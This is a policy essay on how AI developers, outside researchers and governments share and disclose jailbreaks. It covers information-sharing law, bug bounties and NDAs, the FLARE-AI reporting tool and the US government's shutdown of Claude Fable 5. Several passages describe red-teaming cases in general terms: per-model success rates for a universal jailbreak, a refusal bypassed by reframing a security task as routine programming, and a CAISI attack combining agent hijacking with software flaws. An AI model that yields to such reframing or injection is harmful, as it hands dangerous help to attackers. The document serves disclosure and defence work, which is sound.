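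Congress dealt with a similar worry about ordinary cyber attacks in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law, subject to exceptions in another section. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* shields them from lawsuits over this sharing if they follow the Act's rules.

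Two further provisions suit an exchange like the Forum's. A recipient must respect any lawful limits that the sender places on the use of the information. The Forum's agreement sets such limits by permitting only nine uses. Sharing information once does not entitle the recipient to similar information later, so a company can report one jailbreak without committing to report the next.

The Act may not cover jailbreaks, because Congress wrote its definitions with attacks on computers in mind. A cyber threat indicator can describe a method of defeating a security control, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits to controls that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. A prompt injection that makes an AI agent leak customer records defeats such a control, but a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve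 agent may not, because it leaves the developer's systems and records unchanged. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, which may describe most jailbreaks by ordinary chatbot users.

Jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills fit the Act more easily, because a warning about them may help prevent attacks on other people's computers. Data poisoning also fits fairly well, since it corrupts the model itself. The Act gives the least certain protection to reports about chemical and biological weapons, which are among the Forum's main concerns. A court might read "integrity" broadly enough to cover a model's refusals, but a company's lawyers must advise it before any court has done so. In its three statements on the agreement, the Forum has not said whether it relies on the Act.

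The Act may also expire soon. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since renewed it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

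The Senate's version has no such extension, according to a November report, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if Congress also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader was still negotiating a package that might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026).

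The uncertainty seems to have done little harm to existing exchanges. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he reports little change in the amount of sharing, but thinks the Act's uncertain status may have discouraged new organisations from starting. If AI companies react the same way, the Forum's six members can keep sharing while others hesitate to join them. Daniel also thinks a good lawyer could fit much of what AI companies need into the existing definitions, but he would still like Congress to update them, for example to cover distillation.

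### The fear of triggering reporting duties

Companies also worry that a voluntary exchange could create obligations to the government. The Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continuously and in both directions, often about things that have not yet caused harm. They report an incident to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. It wants companies to share near misses and other early warnings through voluntary channels.

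A nearly complete US rule on cyber incidents will require companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The rule would not cover a jailbreak that a company's own testers find, because it applies only when an incident actually jeopardises an information system.

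But suppose one developer warns the others that criminals are using a jailbroken agent to break into AI companies. A recipient checks its records and finds signs of a serious break-in, which give it reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so the 72 hours begin. The break-in creates the duty to report, and the government has a good reason to want to know about it, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer that the company had never received the warning.

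The fear is therefore more reasonable for attacks in progress than for jailbreaks that testers find. The 2015 Act already removes part of it. State and local governments may not use the indicators they receive under the Act to regulate a company's lawful activity, though they may use them to inform cybersecurity rules. The Act also exempts the indicators from state open-records laws. Meserole asked for similar clarity about when sensitive information that companies volunteer to government agencies could become public.

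### A wider exchange: SAFE

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA leads, proposed a much larger exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). More than 120 technology organisations back the plan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. They would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations promptly and analyse the causes together. The organisers have invited others to help write the rules, so SAFE has no results to compare with the Forum's.

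SAFE would focus more on how a whole system failed than on the prompt that started the failure. Its reviews would cover the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use, the people supervising it and the suppliers of its parts. If an AI agent in a hospital's booking system tried to open patient files and failed, the hospital would have no software flaw to patch and no reason to issue a public warning. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects such near misses to be the most valuable reports, because other organisations running similar systems would otherwise never hear of them.

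The proposal also answers some of the objections to the Forum. Its procedures would apply to both open and proprietary systems, and no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings, so organisations outside the exchange would benefit too. However, if a report reached all 120 participating organisations, there would be many more opportunities for a leak than with six, and companies might leave out the most sensitive details.

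A developer could use both exchanges, sending the working prompts to its five counterparts in the Forum and the general lessons to SAFE. This would work well for advice such as barring a booking agent from patient files, which gives attackers little help. It would be harder for a test of whether a model is vulnerable to a particular jailbreak, because the test usually has to contain a working prompt.

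## The case for disclosure by outside researchers

Developers can only share the flaws they know about. Independent researchers also find jailbreaks, some of which work on several companies' models. Supporters of wider disclosure want these researchers to be able to warn every affected developer without facing legal risk or having to stay silent permanently. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a paper by 34 authors, including specialists in machine learning, law and security. The paper called for protections for researchers and better ways to report flaws and coordinate the response.

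### What outsiders find

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a model in ways its developer did not foresee. Outsiders are independent of the company and may know things its staff do not. For example, a toxicologist may see the danger in an answer that looks harmless to a software engineer.

In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports getting past all the real-time safeguards on a new OpenAI model, even though they were stronger than those on earlier models. OpenAI mitigated the weakness before release. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that two individuals reported. One worked on eight companies' chatbots and the other on seven, with almost no change in wording.

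These cases show that outsiders find serious flaws, but they don't show what share of all flaws outsiders find. In ordinary software that share can be small. For example, Google's own staff had reported most of the flaws fixed in one Chrome update. No such count seems to exist for jailbreaks.

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed set of biosafety tests. An earlier round offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak cleared all five biosafety questions. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme ongoing, doubled the reward and announced that it would cover GPT-5.6 and later models. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the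 earlier round, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (completions are the model's answers).

Anthropic has a similar programme. Under terms dated March 2026, it pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants get free access to a test copy of its latest model, with the same classifiers. They may say that the programme exists and they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may store, share or publish whatever they submit.

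Barton-Cooper and Gleave say both bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own terms mention only biology. A researcher whose jailbreak produces instructions for a chemical weapon may therefore qualify for neither bounty.

Anthropic has more open rules for jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. In July 2026, it announced a channel on the bounty platform HackerOne for reporting such jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, and it was still inviting reports in late November. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use the channel without signing an NDA and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Researchers can also publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid.

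| Route | What it accepts | Who can use it | Top reward | What the researcher may tell others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing that the NDA covers |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No jailbreak without Anthropic's consent |
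| Anthropic's cyber channel | Hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Other developers at any time; the public after agreeing a date |
| Anthropic's email address for safety issues | Jailbreaks and similar concerns | Anyone | None stated | No terms specific to jailbreaks |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the cyber channel followed the US government's intervention over Fable 5. Another possible reason is that security researchers are used to publishing their findings and might ignore a channel that forbade it.

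They also argue that someone who is not accepted onto a bounty programme, or who refuses to sign an NDA, has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. This is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. The rules of its bounty for ordinary security flaws, which Anthropic updated in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. In the same rules, Anthropic promises researchers an acknowledgement within three business days, freedom to report similar flaws in other organisations' services, and a safe harbour from legal action. But since jailbreaks are outside the programme, someone who reports one by email can't be sure that these promises apply.

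### The jailbreak Barton-Cooper reported

In September 2025 Barton-Cooper was developing software for AI safety research when he realised that part of it could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Within two to three hours he had it working reliably on one model. He spent about three days confirming that it worked on three of the four frontier models he tried, without adjusting it for each model.

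He then began contacting the affected developers through official channels where he could find them and informal ones where he could not. He and Gleave found that getting attention often required personal contacts on the right team, which most researchers don't have. SpaceXAI's only response was the automated reply to his October email. He gave the full jailbreak to the affected frontier developers he could reach and offered it to any others that contacted him.

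He says some developers fixed the weakness while others kept releasing models that had it. In 2026 he published results for 23 models from seven companies, not including OpenAI, on 179 requests about weapons and hacking. An AI judge scored the answers, and he counted the jailbreak as successful only when an answer got full marks. It failed every time on Anthropic's recent models. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded on 34 per cent of requests when the model did little reasoning before answering and 25 per cent when it did more. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 99 and 97 per cent.

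SpaceXAI's models improved most noticeably. Grok 4 had been among the easiest to jailbreak in late 2025, but Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer, which broke off partway through. The company may have acted on his report without telling him, or may have strengthened its safeguards for other reasons. He would have known whether he still needed to warn someone else there if the company had sent a short reply.

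Barton-Cooper also had to decide for himself how much to publish. He released the results with a general description and kept the prompt private, but offered a fuller version to affected developers and government AI safety institutes. He would have preferred a central body to make such decisions and handle the disclosure.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a developer's silence may be deliberate, because a report can create a legal risk. If a model helped cause an injury, the victim could sue its developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The victim's case would be stronger if they could show that the developer knew about the jailbreak and did nothing. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting the risks their models pose.

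Ignoring reports is a doubtful defence, though. The researcher still has a copy of the emailed report, and a court might judge a company more harshly for never opening it than for trying and failing to fix the problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, as evidence that liability worries developers. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and withdrew its support after a public backlash, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. But OpenAI also pays for jailbreak reports, so concern about liability does not necessarily make a company refuse them.

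Developers also have a reputational reason to avoid reports or play them down. They like to advertise how well their models stand up to outside testing, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. They also grade the reports themselves, often using criteria that the researcher can't see. Even well-connected testers can't do much about this. Gleave finds that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to act.

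### How an agreement with one developer can keep another in the dark

Suppose a researcher in OpenAI's programme finds a universal jailbreak, submits it and later discovers that it also works on Gemini. To warn Google properly, the researcher would have to send it the prompt, which the NDA with OpenAI covers. Anthropic's terms also forbid participants to reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, so a cautious researcher is unlikely to warn other developers.

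The developer that receives the report could warn the others itself, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although the Forum says that its members exchange collections of jailbreaks. The researcher can't check whether the developer has sent a particular warning, and the Forum's exchange does not include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers.

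Some secrecy is reasonable, because a participant who published a working jailbreak before the developer could respond might help someone build a weapon, and the test questions may themselves be sensitive. But these reasons don't justify withholding a warning from another developer whose model has the same weakness, or forbidding participants from describing the jailbreak even in general terms after it is fixed.

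Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially when they may not be paid. Some capable testers may agree. Most reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one user with relevant interests thought an NDA in this area was a lot to ask.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower NDAs that would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but would let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Developers could make this change at once, without creating a new organisation.

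### The proposed clearing house

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected developer. It would accept jailbreaks of released models all year round, after checking the submitter's identity. Researchers would no longer need to find a separate contact at each company or wait for a bounty to open.

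The clearing house would then grade each jailbreak by a common standard, written with input from all the frontier developers. Outside specialists would check whether the answers each jailbreak produced were dangerous. An expert biologist checked a sample of answers from Barton-Cooper's jailbreak and found that some instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the models still gave extensive, usable detail on high-risk topics. Someone without that training could easily judge such answers to be more or less dangerous than they are.

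The clearing house would then notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix. With Heartbleed, by contrast, some companies learned of the flaw privately days before others did. The clearing house would also help developers share defences, for instance by storing examples for training their classifiers.

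After the embargo, the clearing house would help researchers publish and receive credit, and pay them from a fund that developers contributed to. Anthropic has acknowledged that without well-paid legitimate channels, some people may sell jailbreaks on the black market. The clearing house would also publish, for each model, how many jailbreaks had been reported to it, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

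The plan combines jobs that could conflict. If developers pay for the bounties and help write the grading standard, they may press for lower grades or threaten to withdraw their money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't explain how the clearing house would resist this pressure. A fixed contribution, agreed several years ahead, would make it less effective.

SAFE, the exchange that NVIDIA's alliance proposed, is mainly for organisations that have had an incident or a near miss. The clearing house would also serve a researcher who has found a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused.

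### FLARE-AI and the route to CERT/CC

In July 2026, researchers who supported the March 2025 proposal released FLARE-AI, a website that provides a simple version of the intake stage. According to Myers, who covered the proposal for Stanford University, they had planned a prototype website for standard reports and were also discussing a trial of a "Disclosure Coordination Center".

Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the user had accessed it, although developers need these details to reproduce a flaw. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI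 Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in all the forms for a flaw that affects a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because even possessing it may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in as many as 30.

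The software turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other computer systems can read. It then suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report, based on the models the reporter named. The reporter can send it to any of these or download it. FLARE-AI does not normally keep a copy.

At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration and could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. It can send reports to VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC can also look for the same weakness in other products, which a researcher who has tested only one model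 may not be able to do.

FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could therefore do much of the clearing house's work, but they don't pay researchers or publish the proposed figures on how quickly each developer responds. Longpre and colleagues also have little evidence so far that the system works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and these trials exposed confusing terms and missing options. The next step is to measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps developers handle them faster.

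### Objections to a central channel

A store of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place creates a target, and that weak access controls could let someone misuse the delivery system. FLARE-AI reduces the danger by not storing reports, but its recipients must store them. The clearing house would need to keep prompts and harmful answers for grading, and perhaps whole collections for training classifiers. It could limit the damage from a break-in by keeping these on separate systems and deleting prompts that nobody still needed.

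Embargoes also suit jailbreaks less well than software flaws, because jailbreaks are rarely fixed completely. The clearing house might never publish if it waited for a complete fix, but if it published the prompt after a fixed period, the prompt might still work one time in twenty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and their proposed NDAs would let researchers describe the method only in general terms. This restriction makes a fixed deadline safer, but it gives independent researchers less material for checking a developer's claim of a fix.

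A deadline helps even less with published weights, because people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

Developers may also decline to take part, and CERT/CC's handling of the two jailbreaks of 2025 suggests that the flaws might then be published anyway. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it listed as Grok's developer, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, giving five companies 50 days' notice and X 17. It wrote that various affected companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the entries for six of the seven companies record that it had received no statement.

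DeepSeek was the exception, arguing that the reported behaviour was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that the internal settings its model seemed to reveal were made up. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but also listed it among the services on which that jailbreak worked. A coordinator can deliver a warning and set a publication date, but it can't make a company accept that its model has a flaw.

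Easier reporting could also bring in many duplicates and false alarms. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration and allows staff to close purely theoretical reports written by AI. A clearing house would need similar rules. Without them, its specialists could spend their time on weak reports, and developers would have a reason to stop reading what it sends.

### Immediate public release

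Some people who find jailbreaks post them straight away on social media. They may want attention or revenge, but there is also a serious argument for publishing. A developer can ignore a private report more easily than a public one. Publication also lets users and governments see which models are weak, and other developers can test their own models without waiting for someone to contact them. If attackers already know the technique, secrecy mainly keeps it from people who could help defend against it.

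The usual reply is that a working jailbreak is an information hazard, meaning true information that people can use to cause harm. After someone publishes a software flaw, the operators of vulnerable systems can switch them off or block the attack while they wait for a patch. The possible victims of a weapon built with a jailbroken model can't protect themselves this way, because only the developer or host can change the model's safeguards. A fix a week later does not remove the answers people have already collected. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking jailbreaks reflects this danger in its score for how easily attackers can obtain a technique, which is the maximum if the technique is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

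Public claims don't always settle whether a model is vulnerable. When a researcher published an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied that the technique did not defeat the model's safety systems. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, neither side had fully disclosed the technical details at the time, so outsiders could not tell who was right. An independent grader with access to the prompt could have tested the claim without publishing the prompt.

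The information-hazard objection is strongest against publishing the prompt itself. It is weaker against publishing only the results, as Barton-Cooper did when he named the models that failed but withheld the prompt. He recognised that even this could direct attackers to the weakest models, but he judged the risk acceptable because researchers had already published every technique he combined. A new technique would be a harder case, since a skilled reader might be able to reconstruct it from a general description.

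## The case for telling governments

Unlike a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a government can compel a developer to act on a flaw. Supporters of telling governments also argue that some flaws affect national security, and that only a state can test those flaws properly. Government weapons scientists can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, intelligence agencies may know who is trying to make one, and neither group sells a competing model.

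The main objection is that a government may overreact to a minor flaw if it has no agreed way to judge how serious flaws are. Companies that fear an overreaction or a legal duty to report may tell nobody what they find. Both sides can cite what happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the general public. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

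Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

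Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks later wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or remove the model, and that "Dario refused".

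At 5.21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

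### How serious the jailbreak was

That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It had seen the technique used to find only a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capabilities.

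Katie Moussouris, who read the report after Anthropic sent it to her, largely agreed. The company was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. She said Fable had refused to examine deliberately insecure code for security problems, but had helped once the testers presented the job as routine programming and did some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended". That is too generous, because rewording a request should not get past a refusal. On the broad view of flaws this was a jailbreak, but it produced the kind of help that people defending computer systems use every day.

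The government has published no technical evidence for its side. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the flaw or pausing access. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that Sacks likewise accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety. Both complaints are about Anthropic's response and don't show that the flaw was serious.

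Other reports suggest that officials considered more than Amazon's findings. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* (2026) summarizes a WIRED report that the National Security Agency had found ways around Fable's limits on hacking, chemistry and biology. Fortune notes that, according to Semafor's unnamed sources, the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

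On the Amazon jailbreak, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company ran the comparison tests itself, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat them. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can't assess the wider concerns, because nobody has published the National Security Agency's findings. But a weakness in chemistry and biology would have needed its own repair, and the only change Anthropic describes making to Fable before its return is a classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported.

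The government's best argument is that the model under Fable's safeguards is more capable than other companies' models. An official told Axios that those models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. A small gap in Fable's safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's, since a better technique might later exploit it to reach skills no other model has. This would justify urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason for a worldwide shutdown before the government had told the developer what the threat was.

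### The order's legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weak points in Lutnick's order. The regulation he cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted access for foreign nationals in general. It is also doubtful that a foreigner in the United States receives an export by sending Fable a prompt and reading the reply, since they never see the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the essay responds that export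 rules do not treat a finished program as a release of its source code merely because someone could laboriously reconstruct the code from it. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, who had carried out the technical evaluations and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn. A developer would need answers to the first and last questions before launching a model.

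### The talks and the return

Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, to Washington that weekend. They held talks with Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions*. Officials reportedly wanted Fable's safeguards to resist jailbreaks before the model returned. Anthropic had said at launch that full resistance was probably impossible for any model.

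Anthropic and the US government then began to discuss how to judge such flaws in general. Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) describes a planned framework for rating the severity of flaws in new models and guiding the government's response. It would take account of how deeply a jailbreak compromises the safeguards, which of the model's abilities it exposes, and the consequences for national and economic security. These details come from a summary of Politico's reporting in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, which adds that both sides accepted that the government had no clear tools for assessing such a case. Anthropic was also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

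Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government cared most about who could use the model. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. Published accounts of the length differ because the controls lasted 18 days but Fable was unavailable for 19.

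Lutnick wrote in his letter withdrawing the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releases of future models, and report "any malicious activity", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's list of commitments includes early access for government testers and prompt notice of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", but the company did not say what makes a jailbreak significant. The wording of Lutnick's letter is no clearer, because a jailbreak found by a friendly tester, as Amazon's was, is not malicious activity.

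The affair has changed how other developers deal with the government. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part, so the scheme is not entirely voluntary.

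It may also have made companies more cautious about what they tell each other. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Nothing suggests that Amazon's report went through the Forum, but any member can now see how quickly a competitor's knowledge of a flaw might reach officials and lead to the loss of a product. Amazon also sells models that compete with Anthropic's, although it had committed $13 billion to the company and had no obvious wish to see it harmed. Supporters of government involvement can reply that the pressure led to a better classifier within three weeks and to closer testing of future models.

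### Testing by agreement

Officials and a developer handled flaws in another product with much less trouble. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI had given the testers early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes what they found.

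CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help find them. They could let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. At first CAISI thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a type of prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

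OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute resembles the Fable case more closely because it concerned jailbreaks. From May 2025 the institute looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of new safeguards, versions of its models with some refusals removed, and the reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to fix parts of the product, change how it enforced its policies and retrain classifiers. Towards the end, searching for a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

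OpenAI wrote these accounts of its own partnerships, and it doesn't say whether any reported flaw went unfixed. Unlike in June 2026, though, the testers gave their evidence directly to the engineers who could use it, under terms agreed beforehand, and nobody had to decide within an afternoon whether to withdraw a product. The ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities were also easier to fix than most jailbreaks because they were partly ordinary software faults.

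A voluntary arrangement gives the government no power over a developer that refuses to fix a dangerous flaw. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Its disagreement with the administration was therefore about how the government should use such a power and on what evidence.

### Sharing, reporting and response

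The Forum's May brief describes voluntary information sharing, formal incident reporting and incident response. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the harm from an incident and recovering from it. The developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead this work, and government agencies may join them in serious cases.

Jassy's conversation with Bessent was information sharing, since he was passing on a concern about a flaw that no one had publicly shown to have caused harm. Officials answered with an emergency response that they led themselves, and they moved much faster than anyone could analyse the flaw. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence, after a first deadline of 90 minutes. The brief similarly argues that a company's report will be unreliable if the reporting deadline is based on the assumption that the company already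 understands the cause and impact of an incident.

The brief also notes that requiring reports does not give an authority the ability to act on them. An agency that receives a working jailbreak needs people who can reproduce it, compare the result with what other models can do and keep the prompt secret. CAISI can do at least some of this. The order of 12 June came from CAISI's own department, but in public Kessler referred only in general terms to CAISI's role in assessing models and described no test of Fable.

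### Whether a harmless flaw must be reported

The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to report certain incidents. None lists jailbreaks or data poisoning as reportable, so whether a developer must report one depends on what it has led to.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Jailbreak that has harmed nobody | Poisoned dataset that has harmed nobody |
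|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not as an incident | Possibly, if the attacker broke into the developer's systems |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No | No, except in an unusual case |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | No, except in an unusual case |

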